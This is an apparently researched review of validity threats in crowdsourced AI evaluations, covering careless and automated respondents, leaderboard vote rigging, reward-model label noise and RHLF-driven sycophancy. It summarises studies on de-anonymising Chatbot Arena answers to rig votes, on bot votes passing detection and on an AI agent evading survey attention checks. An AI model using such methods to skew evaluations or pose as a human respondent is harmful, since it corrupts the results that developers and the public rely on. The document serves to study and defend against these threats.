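# Threats to validity in crowdsourced human evaluations of AI systems

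## What crowdsourced evaluations of AI measure and how they can go wrong

A crowdsourced human evaluation is a study in which people recruited online, usually paid per task, judge an AI system's outputs or do the system's task themselves for comparison. Researchers run these studies because many qualities of an AI system, such as whether its replies are helpful or its summaries read well, depend on people's judgment and can't be checked against an answer key. The practice is common. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in natural language processing. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online participants, 58 had done so to evaluate model outputs, more than for any other purpose.

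### The common designs

In a pairwise comparison, participants see two outputs and choose the better one. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) is a typical example, which studied whether human feedback leads language models to overuse certain words. The researchers showed each of 400 participants 25 pairs of text variants and asked which one they preferred overall. Only 20 of the pairs addressed the research question, and the other five were checks. One pair at the start contained a deliberately poor text, two more tested the participant's English in a similar way, and two included an instruction within the text to click the left button. The analysis excluded 158 of the 400 participants.

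The extra pair with the order to click left is an attention check, a question or task that shows whether the participant is reading and following instructions. The extra pair with one plainly bad text is a gold item, an evaluation item whose right answer the researchers know in advance and use to test the participant.

Other studies show one output at a time and ask for a rating. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes the usual form, a score from 1 to 5 against written criteria, and notes that participants often agree with one another more when they compare pairs, because choosing is simpler than scoring. But a comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good. Ratings can also be unstable. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a participant who rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's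 polite greeting, three times on a 100-point scale and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Here, "preference judgement" means either a choice between two outputs or a rating of one.

A human performance baseline is the score people get on a test that researchers also give to an AI system. In a test of visual understanding, for example, participants answer the same questions about the same images as the model, and researchers compare the model's score with the participants' percentage of correct answers. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on vision benchmarks. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, and only one of the 49 stated a time limit for participants.

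### What developers do with the results

The most visible use of crowdsourced evaluations is to rank AI models. On the voting site Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, after which the site reveals their names. Arena uses these votes to produce its public leaderboards, as its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model calculates a score for each AI model from the votes. The gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. Errors in the votes also affect how automatic benchmarks are judged, because the makers of popular ones defend them by their correlation with these same votes, as *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) points out.

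Developers also train language models on preference judgements, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the steps. People, called annotators, rank several outputs of a language model. Where several annotators judged the same output, the developer combines their rankings. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to score any output based on the rankings. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. Mistakes in the judgements then end up affecting how a product behaves.

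Safety claims can rest on crowdsourced participants too. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), Google DeepMind recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India through crowd-working platforms. Participants gave an opinion from 0 to 100 on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third then read static cards, and the rest talked for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to push them towards one side. Everyone then gave their opinion again and could stake part of a bonus on it. Google used these methods for the manipulation results in the model card, which it published with the model. The researchers measure how the system affects participants rather than asking them to judge it, so replies from a program posing as a participant would not show whether the model can sway people.

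Claims that a model beats people depend on human baselines. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 of these baselines and concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support reliable comparisons. Baselines also matter for safety. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, asks developers who use a human baseline to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited.

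### Where the participants come from

Task marketplaces let anyone post small paid jobs for approved workers. The best known was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon advertised for work such as data validation, surveys and content moderation. It opened in 2005 and at one time had more than 500,000 registered workers, according to Kauffman's *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026). It closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Many published results still rely on data collected through it. In a survey of 100 experienced researchers by Velutharambath and colleagues, 47 had used Mechanical Turk and 53 had used Prolific.

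Prolific and CloudResearch Connect are research panels, which register people who expect to take part in studies and let researchers select them by background. Annotation contractors such as Scale AI supply workers to AI developers, often for long projects with training and supervision. The two categories overlap, since The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* lists Prolific with Scale AI and Mercor among the companies that now recruit people to train models.

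Open voting sites don't pay voters. People visit for free access to the models and vote incidentally. LMArena presented its anonymous models and changing crowd of users as ways to reduce bias. Without payment, voters have one less reason to cheat, but the sites lose the usual way of holding them to a standard. Zhao and colleagues observe that such sites filter out bots but make little use of attention checks or checks on who is voting.

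### Validity

Validity is the degree to which a result reflects what the study claims to measure. In educational and psychological testing theory, validity applies to a particular interpretation and use of scores, so the same votes may support one claim but not another. For example, votes can show that visitors prefer one chatbot without showing that it is more factually accurate.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies this theory to tests of work done with AI. It takes two ways that validity can fail from the psychologist Samuel Messick. A test may leave out part of what it is meant to measure, as when an evaluation of helpfulness contains only one-line queries. Or its scores may depend on something else, as when voters reward an answer for its length. Messick used the term "construct-irrelevant easiness" for cases where this other factor lets people score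 well without the skill being tested, and copying an AI's answer is a powerful new source of it.

The same work borrows from another theorist, Michael Kane, the idea that a chain of inferences leads from a test to a decision. In a chatbot evaluation, the chain goes from clicks to a score, from these prompts to similar prompts, from those to real use, and from there to a choice such as releasing the model. Bad responses break the first link, and the later links can fail even when the responses are good. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) adds that researchers have to re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new setting, and the manipulation experiments support this. When Akbulut and colleagues compared Indian participants with British or American ones, the outcomes differed significantly in 22 of 24 tests.

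Even honest, careful participants can give invalid answers. Ghafouri and colleagues collected 44 cases in which one person scored the same exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion but respond because the study requires it. Because the sample includes only inconsistent cases, it gives little indication of how common non-attitudes are. But it does show that a dataset can contain meaningless scores even after a researcher removes every participant who cheated.

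### What the annotators stand for

Whether an answer is valid also depends on why the researcher wanted that person's answer. Coyne distinguishes three roles, which he calls models of annotation.

Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to judge themselves. OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early language model tuned with RLHF, fits this model. The researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT "to our preferences", and they tended to reject candidate annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

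Under the evidence model, annotators provide information the designers lack, either about facts, such as whether a dosage is right, or about what a community thinks, such as whether a phrase gives offence. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 research on helpful and harmless assistants under this model because the company let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter the workers by agreement.

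Under the authority model, annotators' answers settle a question because of who the annotators are. A random or representative group of the public acts as a small legislature, and the designers must accept its decision even if they disagree. One example is jury learning, in which the developer decides which groups determine a classifier's output and in what proportions.

The harm from a model-written answer depends on the annotator's role. If annotators stand in for the designers, the answer does harm only where it differs from the one the designers would give. The designers can measure those differences against their own labels and overrule them, and a model that follows the written instructions closely may do better than a hurried annotator. The risk is in cases the instructions did not foresee, and handling those cases is a large part of why annotators are hired.

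When annotators judge facts, the main problem with their using language models is that their errors are no longer independent. If five people each judge a claim correctly 70% of the time and err independently, their majority will be right about 84% of the time. If all five instead copy the answer of one language model that is right 80% of the time, each annotator becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 80% because its answer is always the model's. When a study measures a community's views, the researcher gets a model's prediction of those views instead of a response from a member of the community. Among 127 written replies on this subject in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 24 mentioned that responses become more uniform and 16 that they reflect fewer human perspectives.

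Under the authority model, a language model's answer does not bind anyone, however sensible it is, because a language model is not a member of the public. A participant who pastes in a language model's choice has therefore not voted. Asking a language model to explain the options before choosing is a grey area, since the participant then resembles a voter who reads a newspaper.

The right safeguards also depend on the participants' role. Gold items that encode the designers' opinions suit the extension model. Where participants represent the public, as Coyne argues, removing those who disagree with the designers, or with each other, removes the opinions the study set out to collect. An instruction to click the left button is safer because it tests only whether participants read it.

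A human performance baseline measures the ability of a particular group of people, so its participants fit none of these roles exactly. If a participant submits an answer written by a model, that answer reflects the model's ability instead of the person's.

### Three threats

The oldest threat is inattention. Survey researchers call it satisficing when participants give an answer that will pass instead of doing the mental work the question requires. They may pick the longer of two texts without reading either, or give every output the same rating, such as a 4.

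Professional respondents, who take studies often and for income, pose another threat because they bring habits and knowledge from earlier studies. Kauffman, who turned to Mechanical Turk in 2015 when an illness forced her to work from home, writes that she and many others relied on it as a full-time job. Working this way is not dishonest, and practice may make participants more careful, but it may also teach them to recognize attention checks. Bogus respondents, by contrast, give false or meaningless answers, usually to collect the payment.

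The newest threat comes from language models. In assisted responding, a human participant uses a language model to produce or shape some of the answers. An automated respondent is a program, such as a simple script or an AI agent, that completes the study in place of a person. Of the 100 experienced researchers whom Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed, 44 had noticed model-written responses in their data, though this doesn't show how many participants use models. Nine of all 155 researchers surveyed admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, which had not told them not to.

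The threats overlap in practice, because a person who lives on study payments has a reason to work fast, and using a language model is a fast way to satisfice. It therefore helps to measure them together as the contamination share, which is the fraction of responses that do not come from an attentive, unaided person from the intended population.

### Random and directional error

How much harm a given share of bad responses does depends on whether they favor one answer. Suppose 60% of attentive participants prefer answer A to answer B. If a fifth of all votes come from people who click at random, A's share drops to 58%, but A still wins. If that fifth comes from people who always pick the longer answer, and B is longer, A's share drops to 48% and B wrongly comes out ahead. Recruiting more participants reduces random error, but it doesn't correct directional error and only makes the researcher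 more confident in a wrong result.

Random errors in votes can change a ranking when the true differences between models are small. Zhao and colleagues took 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, replaced 10% of them with random votes and recomputed the ranks of three models. One rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed in place. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, which made their ranks easier to change. Nobody knows what share of real votes is careless.

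Carelessness can also shift ratings in one direction. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. This does not prove that the consistent annotators were right. One possible reason for the gap is that random answers average near the middle of the scale, so if careful annotators rate a dangerous prompt near the top, random answers lower its average.

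Human performance baselines have the same asymmetry. Participants who guess at random pull the human score towards chance, which makes the AI system look better by comparison. Participants raise the score if they remember the questions from an earlier study or copy answers from a language model that is better at the test than they are. If they copied, a developer who reports that a new system matches human performance may have compared it with another AI system.

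## How far bad responses can move a result

A little algebra shows how much damage a given share of bad responses does. Suppose participants compare the outputs of systems A and B. Let c be the contamination share, p the probability that an attentive, unaided participant chooses A, and q the probability that anyone else does. The researcher wants to know p. Out of 1,000 votes, 1,000(1 − c) come from valid participants, who give A a fraction p of them. The other 1,000c come from everyone else, who give A a fraction q. Adding up A's votes and dividing by 1,000 gives

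observed win rate = (1 − c)p + cq

Suppose a share c of the responses are bad, and that good responses favor A at rate p and bad ones at rate q. The error, which is the observed win rate minus p, is then c(q − p). It grows with the share of bad responses and with the difference between the two rates. If the rates are equal, the win rate is correct even when half of the responses are bad.

### Random clicking and the Elo scale

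People who click at random choose A half the time, so q = 0.5. Suppose careful raters choose A 65% of the time (p = 0.65) and a fifth of the votes are random (c = 0.2). The observed win rate is then 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.62. A still wins, but its lead over an even split has shrunk from 15 points to 12. Random clicking multiplies this lead by 1 − c, which statisticians call attenuation.

The Bradley–Terry scores on voting leaderboards are similar, as Arena's *FAQ* notes, to the Elo ratings of chess players. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If A's score is D points above B's, then

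probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win rate of w corresponds to a gap of D = 400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w)) points. In the example, the true gap is about 108 points and the observed gap is about 85.

The original Elo method adjusts both scores after every match, in proportion to how far the result departed from the prediction, so the final scores depend on the order of the matches (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025, *am-ELO*). A Bradley–Terry fit instead takes all the votes together and finds the scores that make them most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so one score has to be fixed at a chosen value. Chatbot Arena set the model Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114 points, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

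Random votes shrink large rating gaps the most. If valid participants prefer A 90% of the time, the true gap is 382 points, but if a fifth of all votes are random, the measured gap falls to 263. With that share of random votes, A's observed win rate could not exceed 90% even if every valid participant preferred it, so a direct comparison could not show a gap larger than 382 points.

Random clicking also makes a study more expensive because it increases the number of votes needed. That number is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the lead. Random clicking multiplies the lead by 1 − c, so it multiplies the required sample by 1/(1 − c)², which is 1.56 when c is 0.20. For an 80% chance of detecting the 65% preference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 87 votes if none are random, or 136 if 20% are. If the researcher could identify and remove exactly the random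 votes, collecting 109 would be enough, because about 87 would remain.

Random votes add few comparisons to the number needed to detect a preference as strong as 65%. They matter more near the top of a leaderboard, where the systems may be close. Detecting a gap of 10 rating points takes about 9,500 direct comparisons when every vote is valid and about 14,800 when a fifth are random. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard, and says there are typically more. With 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a model's rating has a margin of error of about 22 points either way.

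### Bad responses that favor one side

Suppose valid participants slightly prefer B, choosing A with probability p = 0.48. A tenth of the votes come from people who choose A 80% of the time, perhaps because they ask a language model that tends to pick responses in A's style. A's observed win rate is then 0.9 × 0.48 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.512, so the wrong system wins. The same number of random votes would have moved A's win rate only from 0.48 to 0.482.

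With 10,000 votes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.502 to 0.522, so the researcher would report a statistically significant preference for the wrong system.

The formula also works for a human performance baseline, if p and q stand for the two groups' rates of correct answers. Suppose attentive, unaided people get 70% on a test with four options per question. If 15% of the answers are guesses, which are right a quarter of the time, the baseline falls to 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.25, or about 63%. If the same 15% come instead from a language model that scores 95%, it rises to about 74%. An AI system that scores 67% would wrongly appear to beat people in the first case, and one that scores 72% would wrongly appear to lose to them in the second. (The 15% is an illustration, not a measured rate of model use.)

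Both kinds of error can occur in one study and cancel out. If 5% of the answers are guesses and 9% come from the model, the baseline is exactly 70%, even though 14% of the data is bad. A plausible baseline is therefore weak evidence that the participants did the work themselves.

### When carelessness depends on the item or the system

The formula uses a single value of c for every item and every system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *How Humans Help LLMs*, a mathematical study of how to monitor and pay annotators. In their model, an annotator judges each comparison carefully with a fixed probability and otherwise picks at random. They describe the fixed probability as a simplification. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead lets the chance of a wrong label depend on the content and on how the two responses relate. That seems more realistic, since people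 presumably skim long answers more often than short ones.

If carelessness varies by item, random clicking can reverse a result, which cannot happen under the simple formula. Suppose half the comparisons involve short answers, of which A wins 64%, and half involve long answers, of which A wins 30%. A's true win rate is 47%. Participants read all the short answers but click at random on 40% of the long comparisons. A's win rate on long answers rises to 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 38%, and its overall rate rises to 51%. A fifth of all votes are random, as in the first example, but here they are all on long answers, which B usually wins.

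Participants can also be more careless with one system than another, especially when they rate outputs one at a time. Suppose attentive participants give system X an average of 4.5 out of 5 and system Y an average of 4.2, while random ratings average 3. If X's outputs are so long that 30% of its ratings are random, compared with 10% for Y, the averages drop to 4.05 for X and 4.08 for Y, which reverses their ranking. Showing both outputs side by side to the same person avoids this problem, because a careless vote involves both systems.

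Dividing responses into valid and invalid is a simplification too. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each annotator's harm ratings varied within a theme and compared this with the variation random answers would produce. Most annotators were more consistent than chance, but inconsistency varied continuously across annotators, with no separate cluster of bad ones. It is safer to think of c as a share of responses than of people, since the same person may read one comparison carefully and rush the next.

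### Careless and hostile votes on a leaderboard

If every model on a leaderboard met the same opponents equally often, random votes would shrink the gaps between models without changing their expected order. A simulation in *am-ELO* comes close to showing this. It used 4,321 Chatbot Arena votes from 42 frequent voters and altered the votes of some of those voters. Changing all of a voter's choices to ties, which gives each model half a win, hardly affected the ranking, but reversing the votes did. A condition labeled "random" also affected the ranking, but it distorted the votes more than random clicking would because it never left a winning model as the winner.

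Unlike ties, random clicks also add noise. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, two of three models moved by five places when 10% of votes were random. They also tried smaller shares of random votes, and in a separate test they simulated a developer voting for its own model.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random | 10% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 | 17 |
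| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 | 29 |

Random votes did not move models in a consistent direction. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places when 5% of votes were random and rose five when 10% were. Hostile votes at 10% lifted all three models, by 4, 11 and 7 places. At 1%, they moved the models by only two or three places, and one model went down. These results assume that all the original votes were sound. Some probably weren't, so the results measure the effect of additional bad votes.

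Someone rigging votes for their own model on Chatbot Arena has to recognize its answers, because the site hides model names. Zhao and colleagues did this by checking how many words in an answer were ones the model would probably have chosen. The method recognized 91% to 100% of the target models' answers and wrongly attributed 10% to 13% of other models' answers to them. In October 2024, they also used a program to submit 100 votes on the live site, and the site's bot detection did not stop it. They voted only for ties, to avoid distorting the ranking.

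Random or hostile votes on open-ended questions are hard to find afterwards because they look like honest disagreement. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to judge answers to such questions, with clear instructions and no time limit. Agreement was low on every criterion, ranging from −0.12 to 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Other simulations of vote rigging show that models with fewer votes are easier to move. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), moving a low-ranked model up a few places took about 30% as many hostile votes as moving a high-ranked one, and low-ranked models usually have fewer votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that attackers can promote a model more efficiently by also voting in comparisons that don't include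 it. This works because the ranking method estimates all the scores together, so a loss for a rival can help the target.

### How few votes can decide first place

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough for GPT-4-1106-preview to overtake GPT-4-0125-preview as the top model.

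Both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets carry a lot of weight because a vote pulls on a score in proportion to how far the result differs from the prediction. When a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up by 0.05 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, 19 times as much. GPT-5.1, which the researchers used as a judge, rated the two voters' choices as atypical, but that doesn't show the voters were careless, since people can legitimately have unusual preferences.

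Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) extended this approach in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. On the same dataset, they could change the top model by reversing three votes or adding nine. Thirty random changes barely affected the overall order of the 64 models. It took about 13 times as many changes on average to move one model above another under a stricter test, which required that their confidence intervals no longer overlap.

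These worst cases show that the top two models were practically tied, not that two or three careless visitors will usually change the leader. Models in this dataset have about 1,800 votes each on average, and at that size chance alone typically moves a model's number of wins by about 20. A lead that depends on two or three votes is well within that range, but a leaderboard that lists a single winner doesn't show this.

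MT-Bench, which uses 80 carefully chosen questions and expert annotators, was much more robust. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%, to change the top model. They suggest that the choice of questions and the annotators' expertise explain this. Another possible reason is that MT-Bench compares only six models, so the gaps between them can be clearer.

### Errors in the labels of a reward model

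A reward model learns from many comparisons, and random errors weaken what it learns without reversing it. As long as some annotators label carefully, the better response still wins more often than not. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested this by replacing labels with random ones and measuring accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models on which guessing scores about 50%. Accuracy was 84% with the original labels, 80% with a quarter replaced, 76% with half, 72% with three quarters and 53% with all of them replaced.

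Accuracy can understate the damage, though. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on 160,800 pairs of responses after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some pairs. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but it changed which response the model preferred in 11% of the test pairs. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between training runs. The average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected responses fell by half when Wu swapped 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Since a random click agrees with the careful answer half the time, those swap rates correspond to random clicking on about a third and two thirds of the comparisons.

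*How Humans Help LLMs* cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. Some of that noise is presumably honest disagreement, so these rates don't directly measure the share of bad responses.

Wu also found that the damage depends on which labels are wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs hardest to tell apart nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the easiest 30% left most of it intact. A simple win rate shows the opposite pattern, because reversing votes that are split almost evenly changes it little. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs. If so, annotators who are careful with obvious cases but guess on difficult ones do more harm than their error rate suggests.

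Random errors can produce a directional bias. As Wu swapped more labels, the smaller reward model's scores depended more on response length. The correlation between the two rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Training a language model against such a reward model would encourage longer answers, although nobody had asked for them.

Errors that favor one kind of answer from the start are more serious, because a reward model can't distinguish a shared bias from quality. For example, even attentive, sincere annotators may tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this case mathematically. If annotators have this preference, the reward model learns to score agreement more highly, and training then makes the language model agree more than it did before. The analysis assumes an unlimited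 number of comparisons, so the bias does not come from having too little data.

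## Choosing where to recruit, and the risk of automated respondents

The share of contaminated responses depends largely on where the researcher recruits. Several teams have tested this by giving the same questionnaire to people from different sources and counting how many answered carefully. Because they used ordinary survey questions rather than pairs of AI outputs, their results are more useful for comparing how careful each source's participants are than for predicting how many votes in a particular evaluation will be bad.

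### Measured quality by source

For *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) gave an eight-minute survey to about 2,700 American adults from five sources. Two samples came from Mechanical Turk, one directly and one through a CloudResearch toolkit that adds its own filters. The others came from Prolific, the survey company Qualtrics, and a pool of students who took part for course credit. The researchers took no money from any of the platforms.

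A participant counted as high quality only if they passed at least four of five attention checks, took at least three minutes and wrote no nonsense in the comment box. Their account, network address and location also had to be unique in the sample, and they had to say that their own data was good enough to use.

| Source | High-quality participants | Recalled the video they saw | Cost per high-quality participant |
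|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 68% | 83% | $1.90 |
| CloudResearch toolkit | 62% | 82% | $2.00 |
| Qualtrics | 53% | 75% | $8.17 |
| Students | 53% | 73% | $0 |
| Mechanical Turk | 26% | 52% | $4.36 |

Some careful people fail this standard. For instance, a tenth of the Prolific participants shared a location with someone else in the sample, which can happen innocently. The video question is a rough check on the ranking because it was not part of the standard. Participants watched one of three videos and later picked its description from three options. Assuming that everyone who had not paid attention guessed, about 75% of participants on Prolific and 28% on Mechanical Turk knew the answer. Both figures are close to the platforms' shares of high-quality participants.

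Participants in both Mechanical Turk samples needed at least 100 completed surveys and a 95% approval rating, so CloudResearch's extra filters probably explain most of the gap between 26% and 62%. These filters limited recruitment to a list of approved participants, checked each participant's country, and blocked duplicate network addresses and suspicious locations.

Mechanical Turk cost the researchers less per response than Prolific ($1.15 versus $1.29) but more per high-quality participant. It would have had to charge about $0.50 per response to match Prolific's cost per high-quality participant. This comparison assumes that researchers can find and discard the bad responses, which is harder when the responses are votes between two chatbot answers.

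*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, ranked types of platform in a similar way, based on 5,200 people recruited in 13 samples from 10 platforms. Direct panels, which recruit their own participants, did better on nearly all measures than hybrid networks, which did better than aggregators (marketplaces that draw on other suppliers). Direct panels charged more per response but cost the least per usable response.

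Prolific is a direct panel, it funded this study, and Andrew Gordon, the lead author, works there. Douglas and colleagues had no such tie and also ranked Prolific highly, which makes the result more credible. They also describe an earlier comparison in which researchers affiliated with Prolific, including its chief executive, ranked Prolific first. CloudResearch's team then pointed out that the study had switched off many of its quality filters. The Prolific researchers republished the work with a second study that used the filters. Readers of platform comparisons should therefore check which filters were on as well as who funded the study.

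By 2024, careless answers on Mechanical Turk were common enough to reverse the sign of expected correlations. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, gave participants 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one should disagree with the other, so the answers should correlate negatively. The correlation was clearly negative for 78% of the pairs on Connect, CloudResearch's panel, and for 85% on Prolific. On Mechanical Turk, it was positive for 96% of the pairs.

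Kay attributes this pattern to the many careless participants who give the same or nearly the same answer to one statement after another. Random answers could not produce it, because they would only pull the correlations towards zero. Repeating answers in this way when evaluating AI outputs would make separate qualities, such as accuracy and politeness, appear correlated.

Ordinary data cleaning did not solve the problem. After Kay excluded the 47% of participants who failed at least one of three common checks, two thirds of the pairs still correlated positively. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reached the milder conclusion that removing bogus respondents from opinion polls generally improved the data, but that no single method reliably solved the problem.

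### What platforms check

Direct panels check people when they sign up and monitor their accounts afterwards. On Connect, CloudResearch requires a government ID and a matching selfie before anyone can take part in a study. It then monitors devices, mouse movements, typing and response times. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, lists similar measures, including bank-grade ID verification and more than 50 pre-screening checks.

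An identity check makes it harder to open many accounts or to pose as a resident of another country. But it shows only that a real person opened the account, not who or what answers the questions later. Checks on devices and network addresses can reveal several accounts run from one place. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), 41% of 49 Mechanical Turk participants had closely related network addresses, while none of 50 Prolific participants did.

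The approval rating, the percentage of a participant's past submissions that researchers accepted, is the check researchers have used most, but it is now one of the weakest. The usual minimum is 95%, so a participant fails only if researchers reject more than one submission in twenty, and they rarely reject any. According to figures in *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, almost 90% of researchers on Mechanical Turk rejected less than 1% of submissions, and nearly half never rejected one. One reason is that academic researchers usually have to pay everyone who finishes, whatever the quality of their work, as *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* points out.

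In an influential early study, Mechanical Turk workers with approval ratings of at least 95% gave good data even without attention checks. But using data from 2024, *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* found that a 95% minimum was practically no better than no minimum. Kay applied a stricter rule, recruiting 600 people with more than 500 completed tasks and approval ratings above 95%. Again, 96% of the pairs correlated positively, and these participants failed the common checks more often than the unfiltered group (61% against 47%).

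A high approval rate doesn't rule out that a participant uses a language model either. Xu and Malkin required an approval rate above 98% on both platforms and still flagged 8% of Prolific participants and 84% of Mechanical Turk participants for using one. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) also reports that researchers approve AI-assisted submissions about as often as unassisted ones.

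### An earlier scare over bots

Reports of bots overrunning a platform predate AI agents. In 2022, Webb and Tangney reported that humans had produced less than 3% of the responses to their questionnaire on Mechanical Turk, and they blamed bots for the rest. Cuskley and Sulik disputed this in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers* (2024), and the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026) sets out their objections. Webb and Tangney had used raw data without basic quality checks, counted people who never finished, and assumed that anyone who failed an attention check was a bot. The questionnaire was also long, boring and poorly paid, which may have been enough to make people careless. Sulik estimates that 5% to 10% of online data is junk, depending on the platform.

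Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, and colleagues investigated who was giving bad answers on Mechanical Turk. They showed participants with a record of poor data pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, which is called brinjal in India. Although the surveys were meant for Americans, 96% of these participants gave the Indian names. The participants also said yes more often than no, and they guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, as people typically do. When the researchers invited participants who looked like bots to video interviews, they met real people, many of whom spoke little English. The researchers also found social networks where people swapped advice on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk accounts for sale.

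CloudResearch sells protection against this kind of fraud, so Litman has a stake in the result, but the interviews are hard to explain any other way. Kay's data also suggests that many of the bad answers came from people. When he asked participants whether they were a large language model, 37% of the unfiltered Mechanical Turk sample said yes. Another 27% answered "English", perhaps because they thought he was asking what language they spoke.

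A person who cannot read the two English answers on the screen adds no more information to an evaluation than a simple script does. Excluding that person requires a different check, though, because they will pass a test for automation.

### What an AI agent can do

Researchers could usually detect simple scripts by their poor answers, but Westwood (2025) showed in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that AI agents can answer well enough to avoid detection. An agent he built passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. He concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a human.

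The experiment tested what an agent can do and did not measure how many people use one. Westwood writes that fraud with AI is probably occurring but that nobody has measured its extent precisely. His agent also took surveys that he had set up himself, whereas on a panel it would need an account with a believable history. Litman compares the difference to taking money from a piggy bank and from a bank vault. The comparison is fair for an outsider who wants to run thousands of agents. It is less convincing for a participant with a genuine account who lets an agent take some of the studies, because that person has already passed the identity check and the platform has to notice the change in behavior.

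Good AI agents also make the older quality measures misleading. Gordon and colleagues had three AI chatbots take their survey, and the chatbots outperformed the human participants on nearly all measures. A comparison that relied on attention checks and consistent answers could therefore rank a panel full of AI agents first.

### How many respondents are automated

Two preprints from 2026 give very different estimates of how many respondents are automated. In one, Gordon and colleagues used a detector built by Prolific that looks for signs that software is completing the survey. They flagged 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. An earlier version, covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, reported about 16% of 400 responses on Mechanical Turk and under 1% of about 4,800 elsewhere. The flagged responses showed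 low consistency, comprehension and honesty, so Gordon thinks most came from old-fashioned scripts.

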